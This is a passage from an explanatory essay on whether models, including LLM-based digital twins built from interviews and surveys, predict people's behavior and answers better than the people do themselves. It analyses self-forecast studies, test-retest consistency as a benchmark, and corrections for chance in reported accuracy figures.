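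The result is relevant to whether a fair comparison should give the person the same records as the model. These voters already knew the most relevant record, and reminding them of it did not improve their forecasts. Either they were already thinking of it or, as Rogers and Aida also suggest, they did not treat it as evidence about what they would do next.

However, the interviewers reminded people of only one vote and did not tell them how well past votes predict future ones. A regular voter who expects not to vote might well change that forecast after learning that three quarters of regular voters who say the same end up voting. Nobody in the experiment had this information, but it was built into the statistical model.

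The 2008 interviews took place over the five months before the election, and forecasts made near the end were no more accurate than those made near the beginning.

### Friends, roommates and strangers

Psychologists have more often compared people's self-forecasts with forecasts by other people. Epley and Dunning studied generous and public-spirited acts in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), and Dunning later summarized the results in *The paradox of knowing* (2013). Before an American Cancer Society charity drive, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 43% did. In a laboratory game, 84% of participants said they would cooperate with their partner rather than betray them. Participants expected 64% of others to cooperate, and 61% did.

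The students' forecasts about others were much closer to the truth, but a rough sense of the base rate is enough for that.

One of the voting studies that Dunning describes tested knowledge of individuals. Strangers received five pieces of information about another person's view of a coming election, then predicted whether that person would vote. The correlation with actual voting was 0.48 for the strangers' predictions and 0.51 for people's predictions about themselves. The strangers did nearly as well, but their information presumably came from the people themselves. They may have done well by reading a self-report without the optimism that people usually have about their own behavior.

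*Asking about social circles improves election predictions* reports that asking survey participants how their friends and other contacts would vote gave better predictions of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections than asking about participants' own plans. The answers also helped to predict how individual participants would vote, perhaps because people tend to vote as their friends do.

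Close acquaintances sometimes make more accurate forecasts about a person than the person does. Dunning cites a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did. How researchers score the forecasts matters here too. If most student romances end within a year or so, a roommate who assumes this one will end can be more accurate than a hopeful student without knowing anything about the couple.

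Dunning also cites evidence that peer ratings predicted early promotion in the US Navy better than self-ratings did. This may be partly because promotion depends on what other people think of an officer.

Across all kinds of behavior taken together, people are neither more nor less accurate about themselves than those who know them. In a typical result, Vazire and Mehl checked judgments against recordings of students' daily lives and found that the students and those who knew them were equally accurate. Vazire concluded from this and other studies that people know themselves about as well as others know them.

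She explains the tie by arguing that people and their friends can each see things the other can't. People are better judges of their own inner traits, such as neuroticism, but friends are better judges of how funny or assertive someone is, because it is hard to watch one's own behavior objectively. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, tested this by recording 87 people over two days and comparing the recordings with ratings from the people themselves, people who knew them and strangers. The effects were modest, so the theory is a rough guide at best.

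If it is right, a model's advantage should depend on its data. A model that has only a person's purchases and locations has much the same kind of evidence as a friend who observes their behavior. A model given the person's diary, or years of their conversations with a chatbot, has some of the evidence about their thoughts and feelings that friends lack.

Dunning's own explanation is that people think circumstances affect them less than they affect others. He and Emily Balcetis asked students to imagine someone spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students overestimated how often both they and others would help, but they predicted the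 effect of the group only for others.

Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, reported that people who heard about such experiments expected other witnesses to make no difference. The students may have done better because they considered both versions of the situation, which would have drawn their attention to the group.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's 2015 study of Facebook Likes belongs to this tradition, but with a computer replacing the friend. The Stanford News article *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality* covered the study's comparison of the computer with friends and family. The study also compared the computer with people's self-rated personality scores, but neither comparison included people's forecasts of their own behavior.

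The German study and the voting surveys are less famous, but they come much closer to testing whether a model knows people better than they know themselves, because they asked people about the outcome itself.

### Forecasts, intentions and wishes

Someone who says "I will vote" may be stating an intention or a hope, or giving the answer they think the interviewer wants to hear. A model can be more accurate than that statement without being more accurate than the person's best estimate of what they will do.

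The objection has some force against the voting surveys. Interviewers asked people in Wisconsin whether they "intend to vote" and people in New Jersey whether they "plan to", which are both questions about intentions. The New Jersey callers had also just said that they were phoning to encourage people to vote, so it would have been awkward for someone to say that they meant to vote but probably wouldn't get around to it. The 2008 surveys are better in this respect because they asked about "the chances of you voting", and past votes still predicted whether people voted better than their answers did.

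Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016), in *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, found direct evidence that people reveal more than they say. After brief calls before the 2009 New Jersey election, callers estimated how likely each of 4,463 people was to vote. All of them had said they would, but only 47% did. People the callers rated as certain to vote were almost twice as likely to vote as those they gave no chance, 74% of whom did not vote.

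The researchers repeated the study in Texas in 2010 and analyzed recordings of the calls. Among people who said they would vote, those who paused before answering or sounded uncertain or insecure were less likely to do so, and callers picked up on this. Some of these people were probably unsure whether they would vote, and others may have known that they wouldn't. Either way, they knew something that their "yes" didn't convey. Callers had no such success with people who said they would not vote or were unsure. This suggests that when people wrongly predict they won't vote, the error has some other cause.

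Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the German job seekers' optimism. The interviewers worked for an independent company, promised anonymity and asked for answers as a percentage, so job seekers had little to gain by exaggerating. However, it may be painful to tell even a stranger that you expect to be out of work for months.

There is also evidence that people act on their optimism, which suggests that they believe it. Dunning describes a study of a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their finances. Participants expected it to make other people 17% more likely to keep to their budgets but to make almost no difference to themselves, because they thought their own success depended on how strongly they intended to save. The service actually made participants about 11% more likely to reach their goals, so anyone who turned it down because they thought they didn't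 need it would have misjudged themselves.

Students make a similar mistake when they predict their exam results, according to Dunning. They base their forecasts mainly on the score they are aiming for, and they give it too much weight. When they predict someone else's result, they look at that person's past scores instead.

A better study would ask people separately what they intend to do and how likely they think they are to do it. It could also pay them according to their Brier scores, so that people who stated their hopes as probabilities would tend to earn less. It would still need a group who make no forecast, because forecasting might change what people do, although J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes an experiment in a New England town in which asking people to predict whether they would vote had no significant effect on turnout.

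The objection matters much less for incremental validity, because the self-forecasts improved the German model's predictions whether they expressed beliefs, plans or wishes. An employment agency that wants the best prediction can use them without deciding which they expressed.

### The missing tests of language models

The German study and the voting surveys used ordinary statistical models on official records. Very few studies seem to compare a language model's forecast of what someone will do with that person's own forecast, even among those published in 2025 and 2026.

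In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), language models and human raters predicted how people would behave in a digital health program, based on short descriptions of their situations. The models did as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from what real people did. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people. Because the raters were predicting other people's behavior, the study doesn't show whether a model can predict what a person will do better than that person can. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests models of particular individuals, but against their answers to a personality questionnaire rather than their behavior.

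The random forest had no contact with the job seekers, so its predictions were independent of theirs. But a chatbot that talks to its user every day will have heard many of the user's own predictions, such as that they will start running or are about to leave a job. If it then predicts the user's behavior more accurately than the user does, it may only be discounting what the user said. A stranger with a rough idea of how often such plans fail could do the same.

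Researchers could check for this by giving one version of the model only the user's records and another version both the records and the user's forecast. A third forecaster, as simple as the equation in the German study, would use only the user's forecast and correct it for the usual amount of optimism. If the model could not beat that correction, its accuracy would not be due to what it had learned about the user over time.

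## How a person's own consistency sets the yardstick

A person's answers are a less stable criterion than a record of what they did, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. A model that matches 70% of someone's answers might therefore be doing badly or about as well as any model could.

To allow for people's inconsistency, researchers ask the same people the same questions again, often a week or two later. The share of answers that stay the same is the person's test-retest consistency, and dividing the model's accuracy by it gives normalized accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model matches 68% of their answers, its normalized accuracy is 0.85. The 85% that Joon Sung Park cited for his twins is a normalized accuracy.

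In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues questioned 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, participants' two answers matched 79.5% of the time.

To compute the ratio, researchers compare both the model's guess and the person's second answer with the person's first answer. This treats the second answer as a prediction of the first, though participants were only answering the question again. To get a self-forecast, researchers would have to ask a different question, such as "What will you say if we ask you this in two weeks?" Someone torn about gun control may know which way they usually lean and could forecast that answer, even if they happen to give the opposite one on the day.

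### Why consistency is not a ceiling

Suppose a person says yes to a question with probability 0.8 each time they are asked, independently of their earlier answers. They say yes twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and no twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their two answers agree 68% of the time. A model that always guesses yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

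The model scores above 1 without any information the person lacks. If researchers had asked the person to predict their own answer, the person could have said yes and also been right 80% of the time. Their second answer matches the first less often than a prediction would because both answers vary at random, while the model's guess never varies.

A perfect replica of this person would also say yes with probability 0.8, so it would match their first answer only 68% of the time and score exactly 1. The cruder model that always says yes predicts the person's answers better, even though it imitates them less well.

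How far above 1 a model can go depends on how the inconsistency is spread across questions and people. Take questions with two options, and suppose that people repeat 81.25% of their answers on average, which is close to the figures in published twin studies. For each person and question, let *p* be the probability of the answer the person favors, so that *p* is at least 0.5. Let *d* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for an answer that never changes. The chance that two answers agree is then

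*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = (1 + *d*²) / 2.

The best guess is always the favored answer, which is right with probability *p* = (1 + *d*) / 2. An average agreement of 0.8125 means the average of *d*² is 0.625, but the best achievable accuracy depends on the average of *d*, which can still vary.

The average of *d* is highest when *d* is the same for every answer, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. In that case *d* is √0.625, or about 0.791, and the best accuracy is (1 + 0.791) / 2, or about 89.5%. The average of *d* cannot be below 0.625, because *d*² is never more than *d* for numbers between 0 and 1. At that minimum, the best accuracy is (1 + 0.625) / 2 = 81.25%. This happens only if 62.5% of answers never change and the other 37.5% are coin flips, which no model can predict better than the person's own second answer does.

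Asking everyone twice therefore shows only that the highest possible normalized accuracy is between 1 and 1.10. A third round would not narrow that range, because with two options the rate at which all three answers agree follows from the rate for pairs. A fourth round would help, because all four answers would agree about 64% of the time if the inconsistency were spread evenly and 67% if it were all coin flips.

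Political scientists have debated a very similar question since 1964, when Philip Converse proposed that many people have no real opinion on major issues and answer more or less at random. If he was right, the ceiling is near the lower end. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed instead that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind. On that view, many people lean one way but don't always answer that way, so a model that learned which way they lean could predict their answers better than their own earlier answers do.

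### The same problem with correlations

When answers are on a scale, researchers often use correlations instead of counting matches. Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable trait and random noise that is new on each occasion. The reliability of the answer is the share of its variance that comes from the trait. It equals the correlation between answers given on two occasions, since the trait is all they have in common.

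At a reliability of 0.81, the trait's standard deviation is √0.81 = 0.90 times that of a single answer. The correlation between a perfect measure of the trait and a single answer is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the noise is unrelated to the trait, the covariance equals the trait's variance, and the correlation simplifies to the trait's standard deviation divided by the answer's, which is 0.90. The person's second answer correlates with the first at only 0.81.

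This is a case of the attenuation formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman developed in the early twentieth century. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. To correct for a person's inconsistency, researchers should divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, not by the reliability itself.

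On questions with ordered answers, one of Park and colleagues' twins correlated with participants at 0.64, and participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives 0.84, but Spearman's correction gives 0.74, which is the better estimate of how closely the twin tracked people's stable attitudes.

### Easy questions and chance

A model can also get a high ratio because the questions are easy. If every person in a group says yes with probability 0.9, their answers agree 82% of the time, and a model that always guesses yes scores 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. Everyone in this group is alike, so there is nothing to know about any individual.

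The scoring rule can make questions easy too. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced Twin-2K-500, a set of survey answers from 2,058 Americans for building and testing twins. For questions with numerical answers, the researchers gave partial credit according to how close a guess was, so guessing 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 earned 80% if the person had said 4. People's consistency under this rule was 81.72%, but random guessing scored 59.17%. A random guesser would therefore have a normalized accuracy of 0.72, which makes the twins' 0.88 less impressive.

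The usual remedy is to subtract a naive guesser's score from both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) use a similar idea to judge economic theories in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Their measure is a theory's reduction in error relative to a naive prediction, divided by the largest reduction possible with the same information. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the naive prediction and 1 if it captures everything predictable. Test-retest consistency is only a stand-in for the best achievable accuracy, so a ratio that uses it can still exceed 1 after the correction.

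The result depends heavily on which naive guessing strategy researchers choose. In Park and colleagues' survey questions, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and always guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. The table compares the second strategy with one of the study's twins.

| Measure | Most common answer | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.3% | 72.8% |
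| Divided by consistency (79.5%) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Corrected for random guessing | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Corrected for the most common answer | 0 | 0.67 |

On the uncorrected measure, a model that treats everyone identically scores three quarters as high as the person's own consistency. Reports that a twin is "85% as accurate" as the person usually give this uncorrected figure, and readers can easily take it to mean that the twin captures 85% of what is distinctive about someone.

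Another common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On political questions, a twin built from interviews matched 67% of people's answers, and people repeated 78% of their own, a ratio of 0.86. The twin's kappa was 0.28 and the people's was 0.56, a ratio of only 0.5.

### How consistent people are

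*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the stability of survey answers. In 53 surveys, people answered the same two-option question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between. Most questions were a choice between two candidates or policies described by a list of features. On average, 23% of people changed their answer, almost the same as in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, where between 11% and 33% gave a different vote choice a month later. By the derivation above, 77% agreement means the best possible model could be right between 77% and about 87% of the time.

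Jenke and King argue that most of this inconsistency is an inherent part of how people make decisions. Improving the question wording in four experiments did not significantly change it. In another experiment, they told people there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people mixed their choices. The average across eight versions of the experiment was 50.5%.

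I think this is weaker evidence than the repeated questions. Someone who splits four votes may be hedging, and economists have found that many people will choose a gamble between two options over either option itself. But the arithmetic is the same whether or not they split their votes deliberately. In Jenke and King's example, a person who knows that one option has a 0.7 chance of being better for them would be right 70% of the time by always choosing it, but only 58% of the time by choosing it at random with probability 0.7.

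Consistency also varies with the subject of the question, as Park and colleagues found.

| Questions | Same answer two weeks later | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviors | 85% | 0.63 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 79% | 0.62 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 78% | 0.56 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class | 76% | 0.63 |
| Personality questionnaire items | 57% | 0.41 |

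Self-descriptions are more stable than political attitudes once kappa corrects for chance agreement, though they look less stable before the correction. People were least consistent on single personality items, but averaging many items cancels much of the noise. Participants' scores on the five personality traits correlated at 0.86 across the two occasions.

Economic choices are less stable than most survey answers. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to give a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner. A subset of 200 participants made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time. Within each game, the correlation between participants' first and second choices averaged 0.44, far below the 0.8 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* mentions as a rule of thumb for a reliable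 measure.

Yet the study's main measure of consistency in the same games was 0.90, which the researchers got by correlating each person's five choices with their five later choices. Almost everyone hands over more in some games than in others, so people can look very consistent on this measure without differing from each other in any stable way. The 0.44 figure is the relevant yardstick for judging whether a model knows an individual, because it reflects whether the people who gave more the first time also gave more the second time.

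In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 358 measures of people's willingness to take risks, with data from 579,114 respondents. People's reports of their attitude to risk and of how often they took risks were more stable over time than their choices in experimental tasks. A model scored against those tasks would therefore have a lower yardstick to meet than one scored against self-reports, even if both models knew the person equally well.

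### What moves the yardstick

The derivations above assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but it can if they remember the first. Suppose the person who says yes with probability 0.8 remembers their first answer half the time and repeats it. Their consistency rises from 68% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 84%. The best possible model is still right only 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy falls to 0.95.

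Memory may have raised the yardstick in Park and colleagues' study. They compared their two-week correlations with published estimates of the same questions' reliability, which came from surveys two years apart and a method that separates noise from real change. The two-week figures were higher for 108 of 131 questions, averaging 0.81 against 0.73, even though real changes of mind would have lowered them. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants remembered their first answers, or that answering online made people more consistent, and conclude that their yardstick is demanding for the twins.

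A longer interval gives people time to forget their answers, but also to change their minds, which lowers consistency without making the first answers any harder to predict. If 10% of people switch sides between the two occasions and answers don't otherwise vary, consistency is 90%, while a perfect model of their original views is right 100% of the time and scores 1.11. The twins have this kind of advantage when researchers build them from an interview held just before the first questionnaire, as Park and colleagues did, because the interview records the person's views and circumstances at that moment.

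Jenke and King avoid most of this trade-off by asking both questions within minutes of each other. In an earlier study with the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question, though some may have noticed without saying so. A single sitting also avoids losing people between rounds. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first round of Twin-2K-500, 82% completed all four. If those who dropped out were less consistent, the yardstick is too high for the original group.

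Careless answers usually push the ratio toward 1. Suppose careful people repeat 90% of their answers to two-option questions and a model matches 80%, for a ratio of 0.89. If a fifth of participants then click at random both times, consistency falls to 82% and the model's accuracy to 74%, so the ratio rises to 0.90. People who always click the first option instead raise consistency, since they repeat every answer as long as the options stay in the same order. But carelessness does not seem to explain most inconsistency. PPC Land (2026) reported that stricter filtering of respondents barely reduced the 23% inconsistency rate in Jenke and King's surveys.

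### What a ratio below, at or above 1 would show

A ratio below 1 means that the model matched the person's first answers less often than their second answers did, so it doesn't support the claim that the model knows the person better. If the two sets of answers were independent and the person's views had not changed, a ratio below 1 also shows that a better model is possible. But if the person remembered their first answers, even a perfect model might score below 1.

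A perfect replica of the person would get a ratio of 1 on average, but so could a model that knows much less about the person and always chooses the likeliest answer. The way researchers average can also produce a ratio of 1. Park and colleagues report a normalized score of 1.00 for one twin's predictions of personality, although the twin's average correlation with participants was 0.86 and participants' own consistency was 0.95, which gives a ratio of about 0.90. The difference probably arises from dividing each person's score by their own consistency before averaging, since a few very inconsistent people can then have very large ratios that raise the average.

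A ratio clearly above 1 would show that the model reproduces a person's first answers more accurately than asking them again does. That would be useful to a polling firm that had lost some of its data. It would not show that the model predicts the person better than they could predict themselves, because the person never made a prediction. They might have matched or beaten the model by naming the answer they usually give.

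Testing whether a model knows a person better than they know themselves requires a small change to the usual design. At the first session, participants would answer each question and also state how likely they are to choose each option in two weeks. The model would make a sealed prediction of the same later answers, and researchers would use the Brier score to compare both forecasts with the answers participants then gave. The usual design doesn't ask participants for a forecast, so it uses their second answers in place of one.

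## Digital twins built from interviews and questionnaires

The best-known digital twins come from a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). Their paper has appeared in several versions, including *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Every version describes the same 1,052 Americans, but the language model, the list of scored questions and the headline result have changed. Three of the researchers, including Joon Sung Park, later founded Simile, and a fourth owns part of it. The team collected the data before the company existed and revised the paper afterward.

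### From a two-hour interview to a twin

In the summer of 2024, each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The script opens by asking for the story of the person's life, then covers family, work, health, money, politics and race. Other researchers had written it, so Park and colleagues could not pick questions to suit their own tests. After each reply, a language model either moved on to the next scripted question or generated a follow-up, and the average interview had 82 follow-ups. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each.

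They then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. About 28% of the people who finished the first round did not complete the second.

Making a twin from this material requires no training. The researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt, add a survey question and instruct the model to answer as the person interviewed. Some of the 2026 twins receive the person's survey answers instead of the interview, or both. For these twins, the researchers first delete the question they want to predict or, for a personality trait, every item that measures it.

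### Why the headline figure changed

In the 2024 version, interview twins matched 68.85% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. People repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted normalized accuracy of 0.85. The paper put the success rate of random guessing at 27%. Subtracting 27 from both figures before dividing gives 0.77.

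The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and removed 27 of the 177 survey questions because they closely resembled questions in the interview. On the other 150, the interview twins matched 65.67% of people's answers and people repeated 79.53% of their own, for a normalized accuracy of 0.83. If nothing else about the scoring changed, the twins must have been right about 87% of the time on the removed questions, where the answer was often already in the transcript.

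The estimated accuracy of random guessing also changed. A 2026 revision gives 30%, which is 1 divided by the average number of answer options, 3.31. This shortcut underestimates the accuracy of guessing when questions have different numbers of options. For example, if half the questions have two options and half have five, the average is 3.5 and the shortcut gives 29%, but a random guesser would get 35% right, the average of 50% and 20%. The latest version simulates random guessers instead and gets 35%. If the 2024 figure came from the same shortcut, the corrected score of 0.77 is somewhat too high.

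That latest version, from autumn 2026, also replaces OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the twins' normalized accuracy with each model. For Opus 5.5, it also gives the ratio after subtracting the 35% that guessing would achieve.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
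| Interview | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Surveys | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Interview and surveys | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

(The latest version recalculates the GPT-4o figure for demographics as 0.71.)

Age, gender, race and political ideology are therefore enough to produce a ratio that sounds impressive, and a two-hour interview adds about a tenth. In the latest version's figures for both models, the newer model's raw accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher for the interview twins and 4.2 points higher for the demographic ones, so the interview's advantage stayed at about nine points. Opus 5.5 seems better at guessing what a certain kind of person thinks, but there is little sign that it learns more about the individual from the same transcript. Having it reason for longer made no difference either.

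### What the interview supplies

Interviews and surveys give about the same accuracy overall, but they help with different questions. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for twins running on Opus 5.5.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Surveys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviors | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
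| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Personality items | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The interview helps most with facts about a person's life. Even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions, the model could sometimes retrieve the answer to a survey question because the participant had mentioned it while talking about something else. In other cases it had to infer the answer, for example that a full-time student probably does not have a supervisor at work. Both abilities are useful in a simulation, but they would tell the person little they didn't already know.

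How people expressed themselves seems to have mattered little. GPT-4o twins given only a bullet-point summary of the interview had a normalized accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for twins given the full transcript. Twins given a random fifth of the transcript had an accuracy of 0.79.

Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each survey question, using the answers of about 840 other participants. These models were right 72.6% of the time, nearly the same as the Opus 5.5 twins with both sources (72.8%). Unlike these models, the twins don't need anyone's answers to a question in advance, so researchers can ask them something new. The study's best result, 75.2%, came from combining the two approaches by training a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and answers.

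Probability forecasts show most clearly how much the twins know about individuals. For 200 participants, the researchers compared the Brier score of Opus 5.5's forecasts with that of a baseline that used the share of the whole sample choosing each answer as the forecast for everyone. Forecasts based on demographics improved on the baseline by only 3%, those based on the interview by 21%, and those based on the interview and surveys together by 28%. The twins clearly know something about individuals, but most of the uncertainty about people's answers remains.

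### Personality scores and games for money

The interview twins' personality trait scores correlated with participants' scores at 0.56, averaged over the five traits, compared with 0.86 for participants' own later scores. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's 2015 model also reached 0.56, using Facebook Likes. The comparison is loose because that model had learned from other users' questionnaire scores and Opus 5.5 had not, but a two-hour interview and a much more capable model did not produce a visibly better result.

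The study comes closest to measuring real behavior in its games, where participants decided such things as how much money to give a stranger. The researchers converted each choice to a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2024 version, the interview twins' average error was not significantly different from that of twins given only demographics or a short self-description. In the latest version's reanalysis of the GPT-4o twins, the interview twins had a slightly lower average error than the demographic twins (0.284 against 0.304), but no advantage over the self-description twins. With Opus 5.5, the interview twins did slightly worse than the demographic twins (0.285 against 0.274). When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

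Average error can hide whether twins correctly rank people by generosity. Within each game, the interview twins' choices correlated with participants' choices at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.04 for demographics and 0.44 for participants' own later choices. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. This may be partly because the interview covers people's lives and opinions, and few people describe how they would divide ten dollars with a stranger. The twins' choices were also closer than people's to the options that earn the most money, and richer information about the person did not correct this.

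### A public set of 2,058 twins

Other researchers cannot freely download Park and colleagues' interviews, which contain sensitive details. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe a public alternative that uses only questionnaires. In early 2025 they paid Americans up to $37 each to complete four online surveys over about a month. The 2,058 people who finished spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 different questions. These included 279 about personality, 85 testing abilities such as numeracy and logical reasoning, and 34 about economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks.

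The researchers held back 88 questions to test the twins and put each person's answers to the other questions in their twin's prompt as plain text. Of the 88 questions, 48 came from well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price. Participants answered all 88 again in the fourth survey. This is a harder test than predicting one General Social Survey answer from the others, because the model must use someone's answers to personality questions and tests to predict a different kind of decision.

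Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.72%, while people's consistency with their own answers was 81.72%. The ratio of these two scores is 0.88, but it falls to 0.56 after correcting for random guessing, which scored 59.17% under the study's partial-credit rule. A dozen variations in the model and the prompt produced scores between 67.9% and 71.9%. Neither a larger model nor training on the answers of 500 participants helped much.

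The twins often gave answers that the people they modeled would be unlikely to give. One experiment tested whether an arbitrary number influences people's estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Of the twins, 98.8% gave the correct answer, 54, so the arbitrary number had no effect on them. In a task that involved repeatedly guessing between two outcomes, the twins always used the best strategy, which only about 30% of people did. About 45% of people, but only 4% of twins, refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. To answer as a particular person would, a twin has to reproduce that person's ignorance and mistakes as well as their opinions. The prompt included each person's answers to tests of reasoning and knowledge, even the wrong ones, but this evidently did not make the model answer like someone who does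 not know a fact.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) later tested twins of people from the same panel in 19 further studies.

### Predicting how someone would change their mind

Li, Mo and colleagues created the HugAgent benchmark to test whether a model can predict how a person's view would change in a new situation. They recruited more than 120 people and kept the 54 whose data passed their quality checks. A chatbot interviewed each person about health care, surveillance cameras and housing rules, asking 8 to 20 questions per interview. In a separate questionnaire, participants said how their view would change if, for example, the authorities kept camera footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem. They also rated how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them.

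The benchmark's main results were 77.56% on present beliefs and 68.61% on new situations, but always giving the most common answer scored 65.77% and 58.18%. The simple strategy did this well partly because an answer about a new situation counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. On a five-point scale, answering 3 every time would be right for anyone who said 2, 3 or 4.

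People's own consistency was 84.84% on present beliefs and 85.66% on new situations. The best models closed 62% of the gap between the score from always choosing the most common answer and people's own consistency on present beliefs, but only 38% on new situations. These percentages are rough because only 13 people supplied the consistency data. The benchmark tested models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on new situations, and the later models in Park and colleagues' study might do better.

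Giving a model more of an interview did not reliably help. With the full interview instead of five question-and-answer pairs, accuracy on present beliefs rose by about five points, which could easily be chance, and accuracy on new situations changed by less than one point. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a fifth of a transcript works almost as well as all of it, and suggests that just recording more of what someone says will not produce a much better twin.

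Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4o interviews from the wrong person or on the wrong topic. Its accuracy on new situations was 63.11% with the person's own interview on the topic. With another participant's interview on that topic, accuracy was 39.30%, about the same as with demographics alone, so the model was using what the individual had said. But accuracy was only 44.64% with the same person's interview on a different topic. The researchers conclude that models match statements within a topic and have not grasped how the person reasons. Another possibility is that people's views on cameras do little to predict their views on housing. Researchers could test these explanations by asking a close friend to make the same predictions from the same interviews.

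### Whether a twin's answers behave like a person's

In psychometrics, the study of how well tests measure people, accuracy alone does not make a twin's answers comparable to a person's. The answers should also vary by similar amounts and relate to one another in similar ways. Park and colleagues checked this in their latest version and found consistent differences between twins and people.

When run twice, the interview twins gave the same survey answer 96% of the time, while the people they were modeled on repeated 80% of their answers two weeks apart. Twins built from both sources also varied less from one another than people did. Their answers were 87% as spread out on survey questions with ordered answers, and their choices in the games were 55% as spread out. In the typical experiment, the effect on these twins was about five times as large as the effect on people.

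The twins' answers to different survey questions were also too strongly correlated. The correlations were 1.74 times as strong as among people for twins with both sources, and 2.83 times as strong for twins with only demographics. Some of this comes from making a best guess for each question, since the conventional statistical model also exaggerated the correlations, by a factor of 1.45. The rest seems to come from the language model. People's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology, while the twins' attitudes had a correlation of 0.38 with the ideology the twins reported.

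These distortions matter for the claim that a model knows a person. If someone is conservative on taxes but liberal on drugs, their twin's politics may well be more uniform than their own. The twin could still match most of their answers, because most of their views are typical of people like them. But it would tend to miss the unusual combination, which a friend describing them would be most likely to mention.

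### When the person's answer is wrong

Except in the games, these studies score twins against what people say. A perfect score therefore means predicting all of a person's answers, including the mistaken ones. If someone wrongly says in both the interview and the survey that they voted in the last election, a twin that works out the truth is marked wrong. Such cases are probably common. In the Wisconsin survey by Rogers and Aida, one person in five did not correctly recall whether they had voted in an election earlier the same year.

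The same data could support a stronger test. Researchers could match participants to public voting records, as Rogers and Aida did, and look only at people whose answer about voting conflicts with the record. If the twins matched the record more often than a model given only demographics and turnout rates, they would have correctly predicted something about these people that they had misreported. But a twin built entirely from self-reports has little basis for contradicting them. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behavior, such as a log of what someone does on their computer, which would provide that basis. Researchers would also need to find out whether participants had forgotten or were giving a more flattering answer, since those who knew they had stayed at home were not mistaken about themselves.

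## Telling knowledge of one person from knowledge of people in general

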